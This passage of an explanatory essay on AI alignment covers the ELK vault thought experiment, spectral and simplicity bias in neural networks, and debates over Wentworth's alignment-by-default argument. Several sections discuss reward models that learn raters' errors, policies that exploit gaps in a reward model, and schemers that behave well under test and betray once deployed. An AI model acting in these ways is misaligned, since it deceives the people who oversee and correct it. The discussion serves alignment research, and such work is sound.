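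*What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of an online introduction to alignment, applies the objection to honesty. Suppose a network already represents what is true and what the user believes. A rule that scores honesty would compare a response with the truth, while a rule that scores telling users what they already think would compare it with the user's beliefs. The two comparisons are about equally hard. If a user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia marks down the answer "Canberra", the honesty rule predicts that label wrongly and the other rule predicts it correctly. Training would therefore favour the second rule whenever such mistakes occurred.

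As a possible remedy, the same post mentions stopping the scoring network's training after it has learned good values but before it learns to predict reward for its own sake. In the invented example, this would mean stopping between 200 and 39,000 labels. Engineers would have to recognise that point without a reliable measure of true quality. Wentworth expects people to try many training objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well, but he worries that this would select for systems that only look good.

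Researchers could test the premise by planting a known mistake in the labels, such as a preference for confident wrong answers on 1% of pairs, and training reward models on larger and larger samples. If the premise is right, models trained on small samples will not reproduce the mistake, and only those trained on many labels will. If models instead reproduced it as soon as they learned anything useful about quality, there would be no range of sample sizes in which they had learned about quality but not the mistake, and Wentworth's argument needs such a range.

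### What the reward comes to depend on

A network could contain a simple representation of values and still base its reward on something else. The argument that it would use the representation relies on an analogy with how people learn from a few examples. One commenter on *Alignment By Default* imagines a stranger who doesn't speak your language and points to one power outlet, then another. You would assume the stranger meant power outlets rather than places nobody should touch with a screwdriver, although both fit. Similarly, a few labels might lead a pretrained network to the most prominent concept that fits them.

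A thought experiment from the non-profit Alignment Research Center shows how this could go wrong. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a vault that protects a diamond. One network, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Engineers want a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label correctly.

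The reporter could learn to be a direct translator. If the predictor tracks what is at each position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The reporter could also learn to be a human simulator, which uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. The table shows both on invented cases.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
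|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief gives up at the door | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond away | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and tapes a crooked photo over the lens | Photo and tape | No | No | No |
| *New case* | | | | |
| A thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a perfect fake | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers in the three training cases, so they have the same loss, but only the translator is right in the new case. If the training data had included a perfect fake, the person would have labelled it "yes", and training would have penalised the translator for answering correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu say that such errors favour the simulator, but they mostly set the errors aside, because the equal loss is enough to worry them even when every label is right.

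A reward model could likewise learn to score either what the base model represents as happening or how a rater would react on seeing it. A model that does the second, a human simulator, applies one rule throughout, and only the quality of the evidence changes. A defender of the premise might appeal to inductive bias, for instance by arguing that a sudden betrayal is a high-frequency function and so hard to learn, but that argument does not apply to a model whose behaviour never changes suddenly.

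Christiano, Cotra and Xu think direct translation might well be the most natural way to answer, and they don't claim that training will produce the simulator. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method that has a plausible way to fail. Their example shows that equal performance in training is not enough to establish Wentworth's third premise, but it doesn't show how often that premise is false.

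Another objection, from a commenter on *What Values May an AI Learn?*, is that natural abstraction applies mainly to a world model and much less to a critic. The post defines a critic as a network that learns to predict human feedback, so the objection covers reward models too. A world model has to reflect the structure of the world because that is what it predicts. A critic predicts only the reward, which is a single number, so it has little opportunity to learn rich concepts.

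The commenter qualifies this by adding that the critic has to use the world model's concepts because they are its inputs. This matches Wentworth's distinction, since the critic gets the things people care about but not how people weigh them. Another commenter replied that single numbers can still carry a lot of information over a whole training run, particularly if they come from a capable judge in varied situations. A million comparisons could supply up to a million bits. This raises the same question as the second premise, which is how much of that information would be about values and how much about the raters.

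In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (Soares, 2023), Soares objects that Belrose and Pope's essay confuses knowing what humans want with caring about it. He says nobody ever doubted that an AI could work out what humans want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. Pope replied under the post that Soares had misread the essay. He said it claimed that values are easy to connect to decisions as well as easy to learn, so training would produce an aligned AI before one capable of destroying civilisation.

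This makes the order of learning important. Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, defended the view that human values are harder to learn and internalise correctly than most other concepts. Pope could accept that and still be right, because he compares values with the abilities an AI would need to do catastrophic harm, and values might be easier to learn than those abilities even if they are harder than "tree". Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, argues that nearly the whole essay would fail if developers trained future AI differently from today's language models. Belrose disagreed in a comment on the post, saying that the essay's arguments don't require future AI to resemble a language model.

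The difference between representing human values and being guided by them is smaller for a reward model than for an agent. A reward model only produces scores, so it is guided by values if its scores depend on its representation of them. Researchers could test this by altering that representation while leaving the rest of the model's internal state unchanged. It would support the premise if the scores changed as people's judgements would, and count against it if the scores barely changed but shifted a great deal when the response was made longer.

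Pairs of cases like the vault could distinguish the two kinds of reporter. One strategy proposed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* starts from two worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both. A reporter that gave different answers would have to be using information beyond the camera image, though that information might not be whether the diamond is safe.

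### Whether the values are accurate enough to optimise

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, which Wentworth treats as background, argues that leaving out one part of human value could make a future almost worthless. He imagines a mind that has nearly every human value but does not dislike boredom. Such a mind might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

A small calculation shows why the amount of optimisation matters. Suppose a good day needs both comfort and novelty, and its value is the hours of one multiplied by the hours of the other. A person with ten hours to divide does best with five of each, for a value of 25. The learned reward counts only the hours of comfort.

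| Policy | Comfort | Novelty | Learned reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| After mild optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| After full optimisation | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Someone who checked the policy after mild optimisation would conclude that the reward was working. Some errors do less damage. If the learned reward were comfort squared times novelty, full optimisation would lead to about 6.7 hours of comfort and 3.3 of novelty, for a true value of about 22. That reward has the balance wrong but still requires both goods. The fragility of values therefore depends on both the kind and the size of the reward model's mistake.

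Wentworth answers that if the path works at all, the system uses the human concept itself, not an approximation to it. He considers this an advantage over methods that approximate people's values with a formula, because a slightly misaligned system might build successors that are worse. But natural abstraction gives only limited support for his first claim. It explains why a network would keep the information needed to predict ordinary people in ordinary circumstances, but a strongly optimised policy may find situations where the details the concept leaves out are important.

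It is also unclear which concept would count as correct. The commenter who discussed power outlets distinguishes the values an ideal philosopher would reach after long reflection from "human values" as people use the phrase. A network trained on human text could easily learn the everyday concept, but the commenter calls it contradictory and expects an AI that maximised it to produce a lot of performative virtue. Nobody can give the network labelled examples of the ideal philosopher's values, because nobody knows what they are.

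Researchers could test this premise by training policies against a reward model with steadily more optimisation, and having people judge the results with more time and information than the original raters had. If the new ratings kept rising with the reward model's score, that would support the premise, at least over the range tested. If they rose and then fell, the reward model would have left out something people care about, even if it had passed every test on ordinary behaviour.

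## The bias towards low-frequency functions

Wentworth's argument relies on a learner that favours simple rules. Neural networks have one such preference, called spectral bias, which is the tendency to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. Researchers can derive this tendency from the mathematics of training, at least for very wide networks. Spectral bias affects the scores a reward model gives to unlabelled behaviour.

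### What frequency means

As a single input $z$ goes from 0 to 1, the wave $\sin(2\pi k z)$ completes $k$ cycles, so $k$ is its frequency. Almost any function is a sum of such waves, each with its own frequency, height (amplitude) and starting point (phase). A gentle hill consists mostly of low-frequency waves. A sudden step also needs many high-frequency ones, because low-frequency waves alone can't produce a sharp edge.

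With several inputs, each wave also has a direction. The wave $\sin(2\pi(3x_1 + 4x_2))$ has the frequency vector (3, 4), whose length is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. It completes five cycles per unit of distance in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and is constant in the direction (0.8, −0.6). A function can therefore vary quickly in one direction and stay constant in another. If the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, spherical harmonics replace the waves, and their degree, a whole number, replaces the frequency.

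### Why training fits slow variation first

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ for input $x$. In a very wide network, training changes each weight only slightly from its starting value in $\theta_0$, so a linear approximation is accurate:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ lists how much a small change in each weight would change the output. The approximation is linear in the weights, but it can still be a complicated function of $x$.

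Suppose training minimises half the sum of squared errors, where the error on example $j$ is $e_j = f(x_j) - y_j$. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta\sum_j e_j \nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta_0)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Putting this into the approximation gives the change in the output at any input $x$:

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_j K(x,x_j)\,e_j, \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

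$K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much correcting the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$. The effect is usually large for similar inputs, because the same weights influence both outputs.

On the training examples, each step multiplies the list of errors by $(I - \eta K)$, where $K$ is now a table of the kernel's values for every pair of examples. Some patterns of error, called eigenvectors, only change in size when multiplied by $K$. The factor is the pattern's eigenvalue, $\lambda$. Any list of errors is a sum of these patterns, and the amount $c$ of each one shrinks independently:

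$$c(t) = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,c(0) \approx e^{-\eta\lambda t}\,c(0)$$

For example, two neighbouring inputs, A and B, might have $K(A,A) = K(B,B) = 0.505$ and $K(A,B) = 0.495$. The pattern with equal errors at both inputs has $\lambda = 0.505 + 0.495 = 1$, and the pattern with opposite errors has $\lambda = 0.505 - 0.495 = 0.01$. The learning rate is 0.1.

| Pattern of error | $\lambda$ | Share left after 100 steps | Steps until 5% is left |
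|---|---|---|---|
| Equal at A and B | 1 | 0.005% | 30 |
| Opposite at A and B | 0.01 | 90% | 3,000 |

If the labels are 1 for A and 0 for B, and both outputs start at 0, the outputs after 100 steps are about 0.55 and 0.45. The network has learned the average of the two labels but only about a tenth of the difference between them. It therefore learns slowly varying functions, which have nearly equal values at neighbouring points, much faster than rapidly varying functions, which depend on the differences between those values.

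In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this result. They split the error along the kernel's eigenfunctions (the equivalent of eigenvectors for functions of a continuous input) and showed that each part shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue. The theorem holds for any input distribution if the network is wide enough and has enough data. A network too narrow to fit the whole target can still learn the parts with the largest eigenvalues.

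For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the eigenfunctions are ordinary waves. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) calculated in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* that the eigenvalue for a wave of frequency $k$ falls roughly as $1/k^2$, so the time needed to learn the wave should grow as $k^2$. A wave of frequency 20 should take about four times as long to learn as one of frequency 10.

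The same calculation revealed an exception for two-layer networks without bias terms, the constants added to each unit's input. Many theoretical papers had left these terms out. Without them, a two-layer network can't represent any odd frequency above 1, so it can learn $\cos 4\theta$ but not the lower-frequency $\cos 3\theta$. Adding the bias terms back removes this restriction. How easily a network learns a function therefore depends on the network's architecture as well as on how smooth the function is.

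### Experiments on waves and noisy labels

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained a six-layer network on 200 evenly spaced samples of a sum of ten waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the lowest frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency one. The order therefore cannot be explained just by how much each wave contributed to the error.

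The group also made small random changes to the weights of a trained network. The changes damaged the high frequencies much more than the low ones, which suggests that a network needs a precise combination of weights to produce rapid variation.

To check the $k^2$ rule, Basri and colleagues measured how long four networks took to get within 5% of waves of different frequencies. The networks ranged from a shallow one to a residual network with ten hidden layers. Training time grew as $k$ to a power between 1.94 and 2.15, very close to the predicted 2. In a separate demonstration, a network fitted the frequency-4 part of a two-wave target after 50 passes through the data, but needed about 22,000 to fit the frequency-14 part as well. This is about 440 times as many passes, far more than the factor of 12 the rule predicts, although the two figures may not describe equally close fits.

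Basri and colleagues also trained a deep network on points from a curve with a stretch missing. The network filled the gap with a low-frequency wave rather than the most direct route, because even a fairly smooth shortcut would have contained some high frequencies. They call this example rather extreme, but it matters for reward models. If the labelled scores rise towards a gap from both sides, a low-frequency fit may continue upwards and give the unlabelled behaviour a higher score than anything people rated. This would be right if quality peaks there, but the fit would miss a sudden drop. Training a policy to get high scores would then favour behaviour in the gap, even if that behaviour is bad.

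Far from the training data, a network's architecture affects its output more than the order in which it learns frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues note that the output of two-layer networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, grows linearly far from the origin. A reward model of this kind that scores faster running higher might keep raising the score at speeds no labeller saw.

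Spectral bias can protect a network from some errors in its labels. Rahaman and colleagues added noise to the labels of two kinds of handwritten digits. The noise was a wave that varied with the overall intensity of the image. Low-frequency noise made the network worse at predicting the original labels. High-frequency noise hardly affected its best performance, which came early in training, before it had begun to fit the noise. Basri and colleagues saw a similar pattern after randomly changing half the labels in a set of digits. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose at first, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels.

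Human raters make both random and consistent errors. Random errors are spread across all frequencies, so stopping training early would keep a reward model from learning many of them. A consistent preference for longer answers is low-frequency because it changes slowly with length, and the network could learn it as quickly as it learns anything about quality. This counts against Wentworth's hope that training would find human values before the raters' mistakes, since the consistent mistakes may be among the easiest things to learn.

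### Image classifiers

Measuring frequency directly in a photograph classifier is impractical because each image has thousands of input values. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) used two indirect methods. In the first, they added waves of different frequencies to the training labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded how readily the network fitted each wave. The network fitted waves of low enough frequency almost immediately, but did not fit those of high enough frequency in 250 passes through the data. Larger networks learned high frequencies more readily.

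In the second method, the group gradually blended one test image into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and measured how rapidly the classifier's output varied along the way. This needed no change to the labels. They used pairs from the same class and pairs from different classes, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

As training went on, the output became smoother between images of the same class but more abrupt between images of different classes. This contrast was larger in more accurate classifiers. On CIFAR-10, this held whether the accuracy came from a better architecture, longer training, more data or better data augmentation. On ImageNet, the output of many networks also varied more rapidly within classes whose images were more diverse.

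These measurements are limited, since a half-and-half blend of a dog and a lorry is unlike any photograph. But they show that smoother is not always better. A good classifier needs sharp boundaries in the right places, and a good reward model probably does too. For example, it should give very different scores to "The surgeon operated after the patient agreed" and "The surgeon operated before the patient agreed", even though they differ by only one word.

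### Where the linear theory stops

The derivation assumes that the kernel stays fixed, which researchers call lazy training. The network adjusts how it combines the features it started with but doesn't develop new ones. If it did, the kernel would change, and a function that was slow to learn at first could become faster to learn. Basri and colleagues acknowledge that others had questioned how far lazy training describes practical systems. Their predictions fitted real but simple networks, and they left the question open for large ones.

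The question is still open. *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Kalvankar, 2026) studies a shallow network with inputs on a circle, because that case is simple enough to analyse explicitly. Real data have more structure. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) treats each image as a sum of waves. The amplitudes of the waves are related to correlations between pairs of pixels, while their phases carry information about edges. Simple networks trained to classify images use the amplitudes first and the phases later. This order comes from the statistics of natural images, and a theory that assumes inputs are spread evenly over a sphere leaves those statistics out.

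According to Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, later work by Basri's group found that networks also learn faster where examples are dense, so the function becomes more detailed there during training. A reward model could therefore draw fine distinctions among common kinds of behaviour and only crude ones among rare kinds. Yu, Yang and Townsend show that engineers can strengthen or weaken the low-frequency bias by replacing the usual loss with one that weights frequencies differently.

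The theory also needs adjusting because reward models learn from comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, one comparison in which people chose A over B changes the score of any behaviour $x$ by

$$\Delta r(x) = \eta\,(1-p)\,\big(K(x,A) - K(x,B)\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice. The errors no longer shrink exactly exponentially, but the kernel has much the same effect. With the earlier numbers and $p = 0.5$, the score of A rises by $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$. A comparison between two similar trajectories barely changes the reward, even if the difference between them matters a great deal to people.

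The linear description is exact when engineers freeze a pretrained language model and train only the final linear layer, because the output is then linear in the trainable weights. The kernel is the dot product of the model's internal states for two inputs, plus a constant if the layer has a bias term, so it measures how similar the inputs are in the base model's features.

### Value functions and Fourier features

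Spectral bias may cause more trouble for value functions than for rewards, because a smooth reward can lead to a rough value function. Imagine an agent at position $x$ on a circular track of length 1. Each move doubles its distance from the starting line, wrapping round where necessary, so from 0.1 it goes to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 0.6. The reward is $\cos(2\pi x)$, which has a frequency of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value is

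$$V(x) = \cos(2\pi x) + 0.9\cos(4\pi x) + 0.81\cos(8\pi x) + \dots$$

The reward five moves ahead contributes a wave of frequency 32 with an amplitude of 0.59. By the $k^2$ rule, a network would need about 1,000 times as long to learn this part as the first.

In *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, Yang, Ajay and Agrawal found this kind of blurring in a small reinforcement-learning problem. A standard four-layer network learned a smoothed version of the true value function. Tripling its depth didn't help, and neither did training it five times longer. They describe the number of training steps needed as growing exponentially with frequency, which is faster than the $k^2$ growth that Basri and colleagues found on a circle. The number of input dimensions may explain part of the difference. For inputs on a high-dimensional sphere, Cao and colleagues prove a lower bound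 on the eigenvalues that falls exponentially with the degree, at least while the degree is small, but the true eigenvalues could be larger.

The remedy is to transform the state before the network receives it:

$$\gamma(x) = [\sin(Bx),\ \cos(Bx)]$$

$B$ is a matrix of random frequencies that stays fixed during training. For example, with a single frequency, $B = 2\pi\times 25$, the neighbouring states 0.50 and 0.51 are transformed to (0, −1) and (−1, 0), which are at right angles. Correcting the value of one state now has much less effect on the other, so the network can learn different values for them quickly.

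Yang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on simulated control tasks with a fraction of the computation. Training also became more stable. Deep reinforcement learning commonly uses a target network, a second copy of the value network that changes slowly and supplies steadier training targets. On a few tasks, they could remove the target network without training diverging, and removing it made the value estimates less biased.

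These results show that spectral bias can limit a value function in practice, but they don't show that reward models would benefit from the same remedy. A value function has to fit consequences that may change sharply from one state to the next. A reward model is trained on noisy human labels, so a network that learns high frequencies sooner would also learn the raters' random errors sooner. It would also generalise less from each labelled case to similar ones, and that generalisation is most useful when labels are scarce.

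### Smooth in which coordinates?

A function's frequency depends on how a network represents its inputs. Suppose a stand holds 100 numbered umbrellas. Ann owns the odd-numbered ones and Ben owns the even-numbered ones. A reward model scores handing an umbrella to Ann.

| Umbrella number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct score | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

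The score completes 50 cycles across the stand when plotted against umbrella number, so by the $k^2$ rule it would take 2,500 times as long to learn as a single cycle. If the labels covered only umbrellas 1, 3 and 5, a smooth fit would also give a high score to giving Ann number 4. The same score is a straight line when plotted against ownership, so a network that already represented who owns each umbrella could learn the rule from two labels and apply it to the whole stand.

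Rahaman and colleagues found a related effect. Data often occupy a thin, curved region of the input space, and high frequencies along this region become easier to learn when its shape is more complicated. Two points close together along the region may then be further apart in the network's input coordinates.

Spectral bias therefore favours human concepts in a pretrained network if its internal features already make them smooth. It doesn't favour them over anything else that is smooth in the same features, so it discourages erratic rewards but can still leave a smooth reward that is consistently wrong. If the base model represents both who owns an umbrella and who the rater thinks owns it, the score can be a linear function of either. The same problem arises with rewards for reaching the coin and reaching the wall, since a network could represent both objects equally well.

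### Whether betrayal is a high-frequency behaviour

A treacherous turn is a change from good behaviour during training to betrayal once an AI system has the chance to succeed. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope use spectral bias to argue that such a turn is unlikely. They write that low-frequency functions change little when their inputs change little, whereas a scheming AI would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues that it was no longer in a test. They make the point briefly and promise to discuss inductive biases more fully in a later post.

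The kernel makes their argument more exact. Let A be a test and B a very similar real situation, with the same kernel values as before. Training labels only A and moves its output from 0 to 1. Each correction at A moves the output at B by $0.495/0.505$, or 98%, as much, so the output at B ends at 0.98. Good behaviour in the test therefore carries over almost completely to the real situation, and a network that behaved well at A and badly at B would need some other pressure to separate the two outputs.

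The result depends on the two situations being similar in the network's features. If $K(A,B)$ were 0.05 instead of 0.495, only about 10% of the correction would carry over. A capable system may well have a prominent internal feature for whether it is being tested, because this helps predict much else about a situation. The cue might also be obvious, such as control over real money. A low-frequency function changes slowly, but it can still change a lot between two distant situations. For example, half a cycle of a slow wave goes from 1 to −1.

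Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming the essay criticises, raised a different problem in a reply to it. Belrose and Pope might say that training favours models that behave similarly in training and afterwards. But Carlsmith pointed out that a schemer pursues the same goal in both, so it is unclear in what sense its behaviour is dissimilar. Its actions change because its opportunities change. Ordinary competence works the same way. A driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, although only a few pixels of the view differ, and this high-frequency rule is no reason to think a network can't learn to drive. Better networks can have sharper boundaries, as was the case with the image classifiers.

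A commenter on AISafety.info said the argument "seems too vague" because nobody knows how to build high-level concepts out of low-frequency parts or how to tell whether the result is low-frequency. The commenter found the opposing claim, that maximising some quantity is a simple and therefore likely goal, about equally hand-wavy.

Belrose and Pope also claim more broadly that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise as humans want, since otherwise it would have no economic use. One reply to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* offers another explanation for this usefulness. When a network generalises badly, engineers guess what was missing from the data, collect more varied examples and train again, so the finished product generalises well partly because they corrected its failures. They can correct only the failures they see, and a treacherous turn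 would by definition stay hidden until after training.

To make the high-frequency argument precise, someone would have to choose coordinates and measure how sharply the model's behaviour changes along them. They could adapt the method of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, blending the model's internal states gradually from a situation that looks like a test to one that looks real. They could then compare how sharp a change betrayal would require with how sharply the model already separates similar cases, such as a request it should refuse and a harmless one in similar words. If betrayal required a much sharper change than any of these distinctions, that would give Belrose and Pope's argument some support. If it required about the same sharpness, spectral bias would give little protection against betrayal.

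## Other kinds of simplicity, and the shortcuts they favour

Spectral bias, which favours functions that vary slowly, is one form of simplicity bias, the tendency to fit data with functions that are simple on some stated measure. Researchers use at least five measures of simplicity besides frequency.

| Measure | A function is simple if |
|---|---|
| Description length | a short computer program computes it |
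| Share of weight space | random weights often produce it |
| Sensitivity | small changes to the input rarely change the output |
| Weight norm | a network can compute it with few or small weights |
| Extractability | a small classifier learns it quickly from the features a network already has |

A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No algorithm can calculate this length in general, so researchers usually estimate it by writing out the function's outputs as a string and measuring how well the string compresses.

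Two measures of simplicity can rank the same pair of functions in opposite orders. Suppose seven switches control a lamp, which gives 128 possible settings. Under the parity rule, the lamp is on when an odd number of switches are up. Under the lottery rule, it is on for 20 randomly chosen settings and off for the other 108.

| | Parity rule | Lottery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Add up the switches and check whether the total is odd | About 77 bits just to list the 20 settings |
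| Average number of switches that would change the lamp if flipped | 7 | At most 2.2 |

The parity rule has the shorter description, which would be hardly any longer for 700 switches. But the rule is as sensitive as a rule can be, because flipping any switch always turns the lamp on or off. Whether a network with a "simplicity bias" would favour parity therefore depends on which kind of simplicity the bias is towards.

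### Most random weights give simple functions

Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same function. According to the volume account of simplicity bias, simple functions take up far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple function.

A network with two weights shows how this can happen. It outputs 1 if $wx + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise, where the input $x$ is 0 or 1. If $w$ and $b$ are random numbers between −1 and 1, the network always outputs 1 with probability 37.5% and always outputs 0 with the same probability. It copies its input 12.5% of the time and reverses it 12.5% of the time. The output can depend on the input only if $w$ has the opposite sign to $b$ and is larger in magnitude, and most random settings don't meet both conditions.

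Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the same effect in a larger network. It had seven yes-or-no inputs, like the lamp, and two hidden layers of 40 units. Seven such inputs allow $2^{128}$ functions (about $3\times10^{38}$), and the network could express almost all of them. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

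If every function had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Instead, the counts closely followed a formula that gives the $r$-th most common function a probability of about $1/(89r)$, so the most common function appears about once in 89 draws and the thousandth about once in 89,000. All the common functions compressed well. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical expression for the function and with two measures of sensitivity, although these measures did not always agree on which functions were regular.

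A bound from information theory predicts this pattern:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights produce the function $f$, $\tilde{K}(f)$ is its estimated complexity, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the maximum probability by the same factor. Any bias must take this form, but the bound doesn't prove that a given network is biased.

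The 2018 experiment left open whether simplicity bias was the reason that networks generalise well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the strength of the bias. They used units with an S-shaped response (tanh), for which larger random starting weights weaken the bias. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit all 64 training labels, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than networks with the weaker one. Neither kind did well on very complex targets.

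Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average one, but this wasn't enough, because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity $K$. But if the probability falls only as $2^{-0.9K}$, functions with a complexity of 120 bits are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of 20 bits.

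The networks that generalised best usually learned a function simpler than the target. A reward model with the same tendency might learn the main pattern in people's judgements but not the exceptions.

### Architecture sets the level of complexity

Not all neural networks have this bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) evaluated untrained networks with random weights on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by frequency, polynomial order and compressibility. Virtually every network with rectified linear units computed a simple function, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. In networks with tanh or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size.

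| Towards simpler functions | No effect | Towards more complex functions |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear and similar units | Width | Tanh, sine and other units |
| Small weights | Size of bias terms | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling each layer's activity) | | Depth |
| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | | Multiplying internal signals together |

Teney and colleagues suggest that engineers settled on rectified linear units, layer normalisation and residual connections partly because real data tend to have simple patterns.

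The preferences remained after training. In one task, networks had to add up a list of whole numbers and report whether the total fell in the lower half of a repeating cycle of length 10, 7 or 4. Like the parity rule, this rule has a short description but a high frequency, especially for the shorter cycles. Networks with rectified linear units fit the training examples perfectly in every version but generalised only when the cycle length was 10. Some networks with other units generalised in all three versions after the researchers tuned the scale of their signals. A standard network may therefore fail to learn a rule that has a short description but a high frequency.

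In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, attention raises complexity by multiplying internal signals together, while layer normalisation and residual connections lower it. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using new random weights for each sequence. The sequences compressed fairly well, which means they were more regular than random text. They became more complex when the model used tanh or sine units instead, and simpler with rectified linear units.

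For a language model, low sensitivity would mean that changing one word rarely changes the result. This is a different property from having compressible output. Valle Pérez and colleagues got their sensitivity results from a small network with seven inputs. Mingard and colleagues, citing work on transformers by Bhattamishra and colleagues, think that simplicity bias before training may also matter in models such as GPT-4.

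### Whether gradient descent supplies the bias

A rival explanation is that training itself selects simple functions. This could happen in one way suggested by the kernel calculation for very wide networks, where gradient descent corrects slowly varying errors first. In other versions of the explanation, the preference for simple functions comes from the random noise of training on small batches of examples.

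Several results suggest that gradient descent is not essential. Teney and colleagues cite experiments in which networks generalised about as well when each step used the whole training set, which removes the batch noise. They also cite Chiang and colleagues, who found networks that generalised well without using gradients at all. Teney and colleagues then started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function, and training still did not produce a complex solution if the architecture favoured simplicity. Mingard and colleagues found that randomly sampled weights predicted the complexity of the functions that gradient descent reached on the seven-input problem.

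Other evidence suggests that training plays a role. In what is called grokking, some networks memorise their training data and begin to generalise only much later, without any new examples. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each update, can cause this. The volume account alone does not explain the delay, because the memorising weights already fitted the data.

Weight decay also has a link to description length. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies an idealised transformer that applies the same layer over and over and can therefore run any program. Suppose each weight can only be −1, 0 or 1. Musat proves that, for very complex functions, the smallest number of nonzero weights that will compute the function approaches

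$$\frac{K}{\log_2 K}$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program in bits. A function that needs a program of about a million bits would need roughly 52,000 nonzero weights. Training that found the smallest weights that fit the data would therefore also find nearly the shortest program. But the result applies only to the best possible solution, which real training may not reach. Musat also thinks that random weights drawn from common distributions are unlikely to favour short programs to the same degree, so weight norm and share of weight space may be different kinds of simplicity.

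The two accounts are compatible. Mingard and colleagues accept that gradient descent adds other biases, probably by letting networks develop new features, and they suspect these biases explain much of the recent progress in large models. Neither account applies directly to language reward models, because their training starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones.

### When the simplest feature wins

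A shortcut is a feature that predicts the training labels but is not what the labellers cared about. If the shortcut is simpler than the intended feature, simplicity bias can lead a network to learn the shortcut instead. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested the strength of this bias by building data in which several features predicted the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two classes. A linear feature needs one piece, while a five-band feature, in which the classes alternate along a line, needs four.

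Networks trained on one linear feature and many five-band features relied entirely on the linear one. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others made no difference to the predictions. The result was the same with 249 five-band features. The networks could learn the five-band features, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained without the linear one.

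The group found the same pattern in images that placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a lorry. All four standard image classifiers used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from lorries with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photograph.

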